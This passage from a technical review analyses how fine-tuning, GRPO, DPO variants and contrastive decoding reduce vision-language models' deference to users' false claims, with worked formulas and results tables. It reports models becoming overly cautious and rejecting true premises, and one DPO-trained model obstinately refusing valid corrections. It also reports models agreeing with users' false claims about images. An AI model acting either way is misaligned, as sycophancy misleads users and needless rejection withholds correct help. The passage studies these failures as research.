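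Training also reduced accuracy on prompts without a user opinion. On these prompts, the MME score fell by 1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 2.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B after SRT, compared with 5% and 8.5% after plain fine-tuning.

### What the reflection contributes

The plain fine-tuning baseline is weak. According to Pi and colleagues' description, every user opinion in its training data was misleading, so training never rewarded the model for heeding one. SRT-30K also contains corrective opinions, which alone could explain part of its advantage.

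The variant without reflection is a more informative comparison. Dropping the reflection cut the gap from 25.4 points to 8.7, so something in the reflection matters, though it may not be a judgement of the user's opinion. Under the published instructions for writing the reflection, GPT-4o-mini had to explain step by step how the image and question lead to the answer, but did not have to give a verdict on the opinion. In one example of the trained model's output, the user suggests that a picture shows a church in Zwickau. The model describes a mosque with domes and minarets, reasons that the church is Gothic, and answers no, without mentioning the user's suggestion in the reflection.

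Reasoning longer about the question could produce the same results. MME's questions have only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. If a model's wrong answers are its least certain ones, reconsidering alone would change more wrong answers than right ones and give a positive gap. Asking the questions again without including an opinion would show how many answers change anyway.

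Research on text-only models gives another reason not to assume that the written reflection is the cause. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared models' internal states with their written reasoning. When reasoning moved a model away from the user's bias, the model rarely corrected that bias explicitly in the text.

Prompting Qwen2-VL-7B for the three parts, without training, gave a gap of 24.9 points, almost the same as with SRT, but the model changed its answers far more often in both directions. In the hypothetical case above, it would end with only 64 right answers. Training barely widened the gap, but it made the model much less likely to change its answers, which is useful when most of them are right.

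Even the small rise on Qwen2-VL-7B is uncertain. SRT produced gaps of 18.4, 19.0 and 15.3 points with 8,000, 15,000 and 23,000 training examples, all below the untrained model's 21.4. Only the full training set produced a larger gap. The evaluation prompts also differed, with SRT models told to think step by step and the others told to answer in a single word or phrase.

Written reasoning makes replies longer and slower to generate. On one A100 GPU, answering 1,200 questions took 2 minutes 9 seconds without it and 7 minutes 39 seconds with it, about 3.6 times as long.

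### Learning from rewards instead of written examples

SRT teaches a model to imitate reasoning that another model wrote. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score replies. The usual method for vision-language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of G replies to one image and question.
2. A program or a judge model gives each reply a reward R, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
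3. Each reply gets an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant).
4. Training makes the tokens of replies with positive advantages more probable and those of replies with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose the user hints that there are two footballers when there are three, and two of the model's eight replies give the correct number. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the two correct replies counted the players one by one, training makes counting more likely.

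To keep any single step from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the credit each token can earn. As set out in *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the method maximises the average over replies and tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good reply earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

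Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so if a model miscounts the players but still gives the right answer, training reinforces the miscount too. A group of replies with equal rewards provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and G is the number of replies in the group. At p = 0.95 and G = 8, this chance is 34%, so easy questions contribute little to training.

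Li and colleagues used GRPO to train directly on false premises, with the JBA questions. They rewarded the correct format and the right answer, as well as reasoning that a language model judged to be coherent, relevant and in support of the conclusion. The reward for reasoning is meant to discourage answers that are right by luck, but reasoning can meet all three criteria and still misdescribe the image.

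### Rejecting a false description in the model's own words

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, use GRPO to teach recovery from misperception. Their method plants a false description at the start of the model's reply and trains the model to continue from there. Preparing an example takes four steps:

1. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes whatever in the image bears on the question.
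2. GPT-5.4 changes details so that the description points to a wrong answer, and records each change.
3. A separate model answers the question from each description without seeing the image. Yin and colleagues keep the example only if this model is right with the original description and wrong with the altered one.
4. The altered description becomes the opening of the reply.

In four of the eight replies in each group, Yin and colleagues also add an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." GRPO can then compare replies that begin by doubting the description with replies that simply continue. The planted description and the doubt don't count towards the loss, because the model did not generate those words.

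The reward for a reply is

R = 0.4F + C + 0.2 × F × C × S,

where F is 1 if the format is right, C is 1 if the final answer is right, and S is the share of planted errors that the reply explicitly rejects and puts right, according to a judge model. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.4. A right answer in the proper format earns 1.4 if it ignores the planted errors and 1.6 if it corrects them all. Making the bonus depend on the final answer keeps the model from collecting it with a show of self-correction that leads nowhere. Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, go further in training models to check the output of vision tools: announcing a re-examination and then answering wrongly costs a point.

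Yin and colleagues started from about 18,000 questions, mostly on mathematics and visual logic, and added altered versions of roughly half. On four tests of mathematical reasoning with images, the results were:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| GRPO on the ordinary questions | 55.6% |
| False description in the model's reply | 55.1% |
| The same, with doubt added to all replies | 55.8% |
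| The same, with doubt added to half the replies | 56.7% |
| Full MIRA, with the bonus for corrections | 57.2% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for 5.4 of the 7 points gained. False descriptions alone added nothing, and Yin and colleagues suggest that without the added doubt, the model learns to skip the description and answer directly. The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough that chance could explain some of them. But on three other Qwen models, MIRA scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than ordinary GRPO in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

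MIRA also made the model better at handling planted errors, though they still lowered its accuracy considerably. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 50.7% on questions with a false description and from 43.5% to 68.7% on questions without one. The gap shrank only from about 24 points to 18, and it is a rough measure of the errors' effect because the two sets contain different questions. The trained model openly reconsidered the false description in 43% of cases, up from 27%. On another 500 examples, adding an expression of doubt raised that share from 42% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 55%. Yin and colleagues observed replies that corrected the misreading and then continued with reasoning based on it.

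Reconsidering more can also introduce errors. On the MathVerse test, the MIRA model wrongly revised something in 42 of 3,940 replies, compared with 12 for the GRPO model. On MathVista, the counts were 2 for MIRA and 3 for GRPO, out of 1,000 replies.

### From the model's words to the user's

MIRA's main recipe contains no claim by the user, and none of its tests measures whether the model defers to one. Yin and colleagues also tried putting the false description in the user's prompt, with a warning that it might contain errors. They report 52.3% accuracy on five tests, compared with 53.5% when the description was in the model's reply. But only the version in the reply included expressions of doubt. Without them, accuracy on the four tests in the table was almost equal, at 55.5% with the description in the prompt and 55.1% with it in the reply, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer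 either placement.

A model that has learned to reject a false description in its own reply might also reject one from a user, since in both cases the text conflicts with the image. But if it has learned to doubt its own words, it could also give in more easily when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. Testing MIRA's models with true and false pushback would settle this, but Yin and colleagues don't report such a test.

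Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, address a related problem, in which a model answers from the wording of a question and general knowledge instead of the image. They took 540 images and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions about each, giving it different material to work from. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 440 of the images, using a separate set of LoRA weights for each kind of question. The reward was 0.3 for the proper format and 0.7 for the right answer. The other 100 images served as a test:

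| Material for writing the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Sub-questions written in one pass | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| The original question and sub-questions from a chat | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| The image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

Singla and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact size of these gains, because the test is small and part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. On a second test of 200 questions from sources absent from the training data, the original model scored 40.9%. The version trained on rewritten original questions scored 58.4%, and the other three scored between 48.6% and 52.6%.

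The training questions contain no user opinions or deliberate false premises. A leading hint resembles a misleading expectation in that both make a wrong answer more likely before the model consults the image. But a model can learn to resist its own expectations and still yield to a user's assertion, and Singla and colleagues did not test for that.

Singla and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's reliance on text, but their evidence is indirect. Six untrained models scored only 1% to 9% on the questions without an image, so the questions do require one. The model's higher accuracy after training could come from better reasoning about what it could already detect in the images. Singla and colleagues did not test the trained model without images or train a comparison model without them.

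### Whether the rewards teach a model to look

Ye and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on geometry problems. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, once with the real diagrams and once with a gray rectangle in place of every diagram, and tested both versions with real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5% before training. It rose by 23.8 points with real diagrams and by 12.5 points with gray rectangles. For the 7B model, training on gray rectangles produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams.

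On questions where the original 3B model had already given a readable answer, training on gray rectangles still produced about half of the gain, so learning the answer format doesn't explain this result. The models apparently got better at working out answers and could apply that skill to diagrams they saw only in the test. Accuracy gains after GRPO, such as those of MIRA and of Singla and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to check the image.

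Longer training can damage perception. In two 400-step runs that also trained the vision encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the share of paired plots on which the model correctly read a named point's position fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a model can't answer without looking at the image. For example, the same question, which asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, is paired with two versions of the plot. The point lies at (−1, −1) in one and (6, −1) in the other. After 100 steps of GRPO with ordinary rewards for format and correctness, the 7B model's accuracy on such questions rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in training. In a comparison after 30 steps, the model trained with images reached 74%, while training on gray rectangles produced almost no gain. Adding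 a caption that revealed the answer, while keeping the images and rewards the same, cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

The same construction could be used for users' claims. "It looks like there are two" could accompany one picture of two footballers and another of three, and the model would be rewarded for giving the right count for each. A model that always agreed with the user would be right only half the time, as would one that always contradicted the claim. SRT-30K and JBA both mix true and false claims, but neither systematically pairs the same claim with one image that makes it true and another that makes it false.

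## Preference optimization against agreement with false claims

Fine-tuning gives a model good replies to copy, and preference optimization adds bad replies that it should stop giving. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same image and prompt, with the better one labeled. If the image shows three footballers and the user says "It looks like there are two", the preferred reply could be "There are three players, not two" and the rejected reply "There are two players."

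*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), an analysis of text-only models, explains how training can amplify agreement with false premises when human raters prefer replies that match the user's view. Researchers working on false claims about images therefore build preference pairs in which the preferred reply is the one that fits the image.

### From a reward to a loss

The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO has the model write new replies throughout training, whereas DPO works from a fixed collection of pairs. Its derivation starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning: a model π should earn a high reward r(x, y) for its reply y to an input x, here an image and a prompt, without drifting far from the starting model π₀. Training should therefore maximise

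average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it directly. Solving for the reward gives

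r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring reply y₊ to reply y₋ is σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both replies answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ).

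The first logarithm is the log-ratio of the preferred reply. It is 0 before training, and a value of +2 means that training has made the reply e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The second is the log-ratio of the rejected reply. Their difference, multiplied by β, is the margin. The function σ turns the margin into the probability that the implied rewards rank the pair correctly, and the negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss. With β = 0.1, a common choice, three cases look like this:

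| Case | Log-ratio, preferred reply | Log-ratio, rejected reply | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred reply rises, rejected reply falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both replies fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

If the probabilities of both replies fall as in the last row, the correction becomes only 37% as likely as it was originally. The loss is still as low as in the row above, because agreement with the user has become about 400 times less likely.

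### When the good reply becomes less likely

During DPO, the probability of the preferred reply can fall, which is called likelihood displacement. That probability must shift to other replies, and the DPO loss doesn't restrict which ones. A model trained on the footballer pair could stop answering "two" and instead answer "four" or say that it can't tell.

Training can lower the probability of the preferred reply partly because it resembles the rejected one. The loss pushes the two replies' log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal force, 0.038 per unit at a margin of 0.5. If both replies open with "There are", those words have the same probability in each, so their effects cancel out. Once the preferred reply says "three" and the rejected one says "two", the effects of the next word, "players", no longer cancel, even though both replies use it. Training lowers the probability of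 "players" after "two", and because the same weights produce both replies, it can also lower that probability after "three".

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that displacement does particular harm in vision-language models, because the lost probability drifts towards whatever is typical in text. Their remedy weakens the push against the rejected reply once the pair is far enough apart. Writing r₊ and r₋ for β times the two log-ratios, the loss becomes

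L = −log σ(r₊ − s × r₋), with s = (r₊ − T) / r₋, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The target T is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two replies, and training treats s as a constant when computing gradients. For two replies of ten tokens each, T is 2. If r₊ is 0.2 and r₋ is −0.3, the margin of 0.5 is below the target, so s is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If r₊ is 1 and r₋ is −2, the margin of 3 exceeds the target and s falls to 0.5. This halves the downward push on the rejected reply and leaves the preferred reply at full weight. In practice, the experiments kept s between 0.3 and 0.95.

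Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 private preference pairs. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies with access to the image, and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the image. Average rewards at the end of training were about +2 for preferred replies and −25 for rejected ones with ordinary DPO, and about +10 and −20 with ACPO.

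With β = 0.1, a reward of +2 corresponds to a log-ratio of +20, so the preferred replies were, on average, far more likely than before training. Ordinary DPO had lost part of an early gain, which is a milder result than the one in the last row of the table, though some individual replies may have become less likely.

On POPE, the test of object presence, DPO lowered the 14B model's score from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. For the 8B model, the scores were 88.8 before training, 86.9 with DPO and 89.3 with ACPO. DPO-Shift, an earlier remedy that makes a fixed adjustment to the loss, reached 89.0 on the larger model but only 86.9 on the smaller one. ACPO therefore avoids the drop seen with DPO, but improves on the original scores by less than a point. Its benchmarks cover general hallucination, instruction following, reasoning and text reading, but none measures deference to a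 user's false claim.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and DPO against pushback

Li and colleagues used their MM-SY benchmark to test DPO against users' objections. Its questions cover ten tasks, including colour, counting, position and sport. The user objects in one of three tones: a suggestion to consider another answer, a polite hint that the first answer was wrong, or a flat rejection.

The study compared three remedies on LLaVA-1.5. The simplest was a prompt telling the model that it is confident and stands up for what is right. Fine-tuning repeated LLaVA's instruction training but replaced 1,000 of its 665,000 ordinary examples with synthetic dialogues. DPO used 10,000 synthetic dialogues, including the same 1,000.

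Both kinds of training covered correct and incorrect user objections. If the model's first answer was right, the preferred reply in the DPO pair kept that answer and the rejected reply abandoned it. If the first answer was wrong, the preferred reply adopted the user's correction. The loss was the unweighted sum of the losses for the two cases, with β = 0.1.

The published version of the study adds a second model, InternVL-1.5, and a second measure of correction, in which the user says the answer is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. The discrimination gap uses the correction rate when the user supplies the right answer.

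| Model | Method | Neutral accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Discrimination gap | Correction rate, no answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 | 3.0% |
| | Prompt | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 | 8.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 | 24.6% |
| | DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 | 0.1% |
| InternVL-1.5 | None | 93.2% | 90.6% | 98.6% | 8.0 | 33.0% |
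| | Prompt | 93.1% | 77.7% | 94.7% | 17.0 | 25.5% |
| | Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 1.0 | 16.0% |
| | DPO | 93.7% | 13.2% | 29.7% | 16.5 | 35.2% |

On LLaVA-1.5, DPO almost eliminated both sycophancy and correction. The model accepted the user's right answer for roughly four of its approximately 235 wrong answers. Its slightly negative gap means that it gave way even less often to true claims than to false ones. Fine-tuning left more sycophancy, but the resulting model could tell true claims from false ones to some degree.

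DPO used ten times as many synthetic dialogues as fine-tuning did and trained only on them, whereas they made up about 0.15% of the fine-tuning data. Some of DPO's stronger effect in both directions may come from this difference in data rather than from the loss.

The obstinacy is harder to explain, because half of the DPO objective rewarded the model for accepting true corrections. Li and colleagues searched extensively for better training settings, but the LLaVA model stayed obstinate in every case. They attribute this to its low "inherent helpfulness". Untrained LLaVA corrected only 3.0% of its wrong answers when the user didn't supply a replacement answer. Nearly all its apparent corrections were therefore copies of the user's answer, and few remained once training discouraged copying. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in text-only models. In *Pressure, What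 Pressure?*, they argue that a single reward score does not distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence, and they train against the two faults with separate reward terms.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. On InternVL-1.5, it produced less sycophancy and more correction than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO suits models that are already moderately able to correct themselves, but two models are little evidence for such a rule. InternVL also answered only about 100 questions wrongly, so the difference between correction rates of 29.7% and 19.2% amounts to about ten questions. The 33.0% and 35.2% in the last column also warrant caution, because a model that dropped its first answer whenever the user objected and guessed among the other three options would score 33%.

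Whether it is bad for a model to rarely change its answers depends on when users object. If users contradicted every answer, right or wrong, LLaVA would finish 100 questions with about 20 right answers without further training, 71 after fine-tuning and 80 after DPO. If users objected only to wrong answers, the fine-tuned model would finish with about 93 right answers and the DPO model with about 85.

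Li and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the upper layers, both kinds of training increased attention to the image tokens, and DPO increased it more, which led them to try amplifying this attention directly. But the LLaVA model that attended most to the image also rejected nearly every valid correction, so a model can apparently attend more to the image without checking the user's claim against it. The experiments don't show whether the training would help on kinds of questions outside the benchmark's ten tasks.

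### Pairs built on false premises

DPO can also target false premises. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Antidote*, build pairs without a person or a stronger vision-language model writing the replies:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V2, reads a caption and lists the objects in the scene, along with others that would be typical there but are missing.
2. An image generator produces the scene with an instruction to leave out the missing objects, and an object detector checks the result.
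3. DeepSeek-V2 writes a question that takes a missing object for granted, such as "What is the brand of the car?"
4. The model that is to be trained answers the question twice, once as written and once with the added fact that there is no car.
5. The answer given with the fact becomes the preferred reply and the original answer the rejected one. DPO then trains on the question without the fact.

The model writes both replies, so they are similar in style and differ mainly in whether they accept the false claim about the car. Step 5 discards pairs whose replies are nearly the same, because the model would learn nothing from them.

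In early runs that trained on false premises alone, the model became overly cautious, much as in fine-tuning. The training set therefore also includes questions with true premises, direct questions about whether an object is present, and requests for descriptions. The true-premise pairs may protect against this caution less than they seem to. If the model already accepts a true premise, both its original and corrected answers accept it, so training on the pair never penalises a needless objection.

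Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, extend this approach with HalluVL-DPO. They first built a benchmark, HalluScope, to distinguish errors caused by poor visual perception from errors caused by relying too much on the prompt. For each image, it lists an object that is present, an unrelated object that is absent, and a plausible object that is absent. In one image of a baseball game, no one wears a baseball cap. The model is asked whether the image contains a cap and, separately, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

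On images with objects drawn from COCO labels, five open models recognised present objects at least 92% of the time and correctly denied unrelated ones at least 85% of the time. They did worse on plausible but absent objects, correctly denying 55% to 87% of them, and worse still on false premises about those same objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 65% of the false premises, InternVL3.5-8B 42% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 6%. Many failures therefore involve objects that the model can correctly identify as absent when asked directly.

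HalluVL-DPO trains on 20,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. About a third concern premises, split evenly between true and false, and the rest cover object presence, descriptions and attributes. To produce the two replies, Khayatan and colleagues add true or false hints about which objects are present. In the attribute pairs, another language model writes a rejected reply that accepts the right object but describes it wrongly. A weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3. Near-paraphrases get a weight of 1, and pairs in which one reply denies a false premise and the other accepts it get a weight of 3.

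The table gives the results, along with Khayatan and colleagues' own runs of Antidote's data mix. CP-Bench, the benchmark introduced with Antidote, has 500 questions with false premises and 500 with true ones.

| Model | Training | False premises rejected, HalluScope | Same objects denied when asked directly | False premises rejected, CP-Bench | True premises accepted, CP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
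| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 5.9% | 58.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| | Antidote, original settings | 39.9% | 60.1% | 27.7% | 90.3% |
| | Antidote, retuned settings | 81.8% | 53.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 83.5% | 76.5% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| | HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.7% | 81.3% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 58.0% | 85.3% | 19.2% | 88.0% |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 80.4% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| | HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 82.8% | 84.8% | 75.0% | 69.6% |

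These gains on users' false premises are large and hold for both a weak model and a stronger one, but after weighted training, both models failed on roughly three in ten of CP-Bench's true premises. LLaVA had accepted all of them before training. If wrongly accepting a premise and wrongly rejecting one count equally, the trained models handle more premises correctly than the untrained ones only when false premises make up more than about a quarter of all questions. CP-Bench's questions are deliberately difficult, so the trained models may fail less often on ordinary true premises.

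LLaVA also lost some general ability. Its score on the perception part of MME fell from 1,493 to 1,360 with HalluVL-DPO and to 1,315 with the weighted version. Qwen2-VL's score barely changed.

Training settings mattered as much as the design of the preference pairs. LLaVA rejected 28% of CP-Bench's false premises when trained with Antidote's original settings. With retuned settings, it rejected 79%, more than with either version of HalluVL-DPO.

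The two HalluScope columns show more about what the models learned because they concern the same objects in the same images. The retuned Antidote model rejected 81.8% of the false premises but denied only 53.9% of the objects when asked directly. For at least 27.9% of the images, it rejected a question that assumed the object was present, such as one about a cap's logo, but failed to deny the object when asked directly. The model seems to have learned to respond to the form of the question, since a model that had checked for the object should deny it both times. With HalluVL-DPO, the two rates are much closer. Better checking would produce this result, but similar rates don't prove that the model checks better.

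The form of the question also seems to matter. When one type of pair was left out at a time, performance fell mostly on benchmarks with similarly structured questions. The exception was the attribute pairs, whose removal lowered performance on every benchmark. These pairs require the model to choose between two descriptions of an object that is present, so a general habit of objecting doesn't help. HalluVL-DPO's tests of false claims cover premises about absent objects, but not leading hints or pushback.

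### Making the preference depend on context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context Blindness in DPO* that DPO may teach a model which reply to prefer without teaching it to use the information that makes the reply better. They measure this with the contextual preference gain, which is a pair's margin with a helpful caption in the prompt minus its margin without the caption. The gains clustered near zero for models trained with DPO and two of its variants. Models with larger gains hallucinated less, although this correlation doesn't establish causation.

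Their method, C²-DPO, rewards the gain directly:

L = L_DPO(with caption) − λ₁ log σ(gain) + λ₂ L_DPO(without caption).

Optimizing the middle term alone could make the model worse without the caption, since lowering the margin in that case also raises the gain. The last term guards against this by requiring the model to prefer the right reply even when the caption is missing. In tests that left out one term at a time, the two extra terms reduced hallucination appreciably only when used together.

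Adding captions to DPO reduced hallucination much more than the further change made by C²-DPO. On Object HalBench, 52.7% of responses from LLaVA-1.5 without preference training mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. DPO without captions reduced this to 27.4%, DPO with captions to 5.9%, and C²-DPO to 4.8%. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the rate was 2.5% with DPO and captions and 1.6% with C²-DPO. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

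Ko and colleagues tested C²-DPO on hallucination and general ability, and it is unclear whether it would reduce deference to users' false claims. Both versions of the prompt include the image, and the added context is mainly an accurate caption. This trains the model to let helpful text strengthen its preferences, but gives it no practice at rejecting text that contradicts the image. Because a user's false claim is also extra text in the prompt, the training could conceivably make the model more receptive to it.

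### Changing the image instead of the reply

The preference pairs so far contrast two replies to the same image, so a model may be able to identify the better reply from its wording alone, as it can in fine-tuning. DPO does not guarantee that a model will use the image better. *To See or To Please*, the study of answers to blank images, documents two DPO-based interventions that failed.

Image-side pairs reverse the arrangement. They keep one reply y and contrast two images, m and m′. "There are three players" should be more likely with a picture of three players than with a picture of two. Earlier methods such as mDPO put this contrast into the usual formula:

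L = −log σ( β log [π(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m, x)] − β log [π(y | m′, x) / π₀(y | m′, x)] ),

where x is now the text prompt alone.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that the derivation of DPO does not support this loss. In ordinary DPO, the partition function cancels because both replies share the same input. Here the inputs differ, so the true difference in rewards includes an extra term, β log [Z(m, x) / Z(m′, x)], which the loss ignores. If that term were −0.5 for some pair and the computed margin were 0.5, the true rewards would be equal. The term varies from pair to pair and is hard to compute.

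Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also object, in *HII-DPO*, that the loss lowers the probability of the whole reply when it is paired with the second image, including the parts that are still true. If m′ shows two players in red shirts, training against the reply "There are three players in red shirts" discourages both the wrong number and the correct shirt colour. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes models give shorter, less detailed replies. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.2% before training, 47.3% after mDPO and 48.0% after a related method, Re-Align.

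Their alternative goes back to comparing two replies, but uses a difficult image. They mask an object that the scene strongly suggests, such as the sink in a bathroom, and keep the images for which at least half of the model's descriptions still mention the object. The preferred and rejected replies start the same way and differ in a single sentence, which in the rejected reply mentions something that isn't in the image. On a test made of such images, 68.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mentioned the missing object before training and 18.8% did afterwards. When asked directly whether the object was visible, the model wrongly answered yes 52.2% of the time before training and 28.1% afterwards. Its TextVQA score stayed at 58.2%.

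Yang and colleagues then added image-side pairs built from the masked images to another training set. Errors on direct questions fell further, to 13.5%, and the TextVQA score was only 0.7 points lower than after the same training without these pairs. The ten-point drops of mDPO and Re-Align may therefore be due as much to their training data as to their loss functions.

Deng and colleagues' own method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), keeps the contrast between images while fixing the derivation. It puts both images into one prompt, adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image", and contrasts two replies. If the first image shows three players and the second shows two, "three" is the preferred reply when the instruction names the first image, and "two" is preferred when it names the second. Both replies now share the same input, so the partition function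 cancels again. Because the preferred reply depends on which image the instruction names, the model has to use that image.

Users normally send a single image, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with ordinary DPO. Another loss term moves the single-image preferences towards the two-image ones, only where the two-image version ranks the replies correctly and with more confidence than the single-image version.

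The second image also has to be hard to reject. Earlier methods generated it from text, so a model could reject it by its style or background. Deng and colleagues instead use an image editor to change one detail of the original. The edited images averaged a similarity score of 94.7 to their originals, compared with 72.9 for generated images. Of the 19,453 edited examples, 10,632 change an attribute, 7,993 add or remove something, and 828 change a relation.

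| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision, generated images | LLaVA-OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

The scores are averages over five benchmarks of hallucination, perception and robustness to image distortions. IC-VCO scored highest in every column, but beat the best earlier method by about a point or less. On spatial relations, its LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave model fell from 74.5 to 70.5 after training on edited images. Deng and colleagues suggest that such mixed results may be partly due to the small number of relation edits.

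The figures also suggest that the mathematical objection has a limited practical effect. mDPO ignores the leftover term, yet it beat ordinary DPO in all four comparisons. When Deng and colleagues tested the image-side loss by itself, it scored below ordinary DPO, by 2.0 points with generated images and 0.6 with edited ones. But that comparison also changes what the pair contrasts, so the leftover term may not account for the whole difference. A closer test reintroduced the mismatch inside the two-image prompt by varying the instruction, and performance fell less.

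The most important component of IC-VCO was its protection against likelihood displacement. Like mDPO, IC-VCO includes an anchor term, −log σ(β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)]), which depends only on the preferred reply. In the earlier example, DPO assigned both outcomes a loss of 0.474, but the anchor term is 0.598 when the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2 and 0.744 when it has −1. Removing the anchor terms lowered the average score from 63.4 to 61.2, while removing the link between the two-image and single-image preferences lowered it only to 63.0. The anchor may also explain some of mDPO's lead over ordinary DPO.

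Neither HII-DPO nor IC-VCO has results on users' false claims. IC-VCO's image pairs, like the paired plots that Ye and colleagues used with GRPO, could be adapted to such claims because the same statement is true of one image in each pair and false of the other.

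## Contrastive decoding with distorted images and altered instructions

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks each word without changing its weights, so it needs no training data. At every step, the model runs once on the user's input and once on a version altered to bring out its mistakes, and the method lowers the scores of words the second run favours. Researchers have used it widely to reduce hallucination. Its developers expected it to tie answers more closely to the image, but controlled studies published since 2025 attribute most of the best-known versions' gains to other causes.

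### Two runs and a cutoff

The second run is the reference branch. If z(w) is the logit of token w on the real input and z′(w) is its logit in the reference branch, the model chooses its next token using

z_cd(w) = (1 + α) z(w) − α z′(w) = z(w) + α [z(w) − z′(w)].

The contrast weight α is usually 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token becomes more likely relative to another when its logit increases more from the reference branch to the real input.

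Subtraction can also promote nonsense. A token with a logit of −5 on the real input and −12 in the reference branch ends up at +2, although both runs consider it nearly impossible. The usual methods therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which keeps a token only if

p(w) ≥ τ × (probability of the likeliest token).

Both probabilities come from the real input, before any contrast. A common setting is τ = 0.1.

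The cutoff limits the method to correcting mistakes about which the model already has some doubt. If a wrong answer's logit exceeds the right one's by more than ln 10, or about 2.3, the right answer has less than a tenth of the wrong one's probability, and the cutoff removes it regardless of the contrast weight.

### Adding noise or a disturbing prefix

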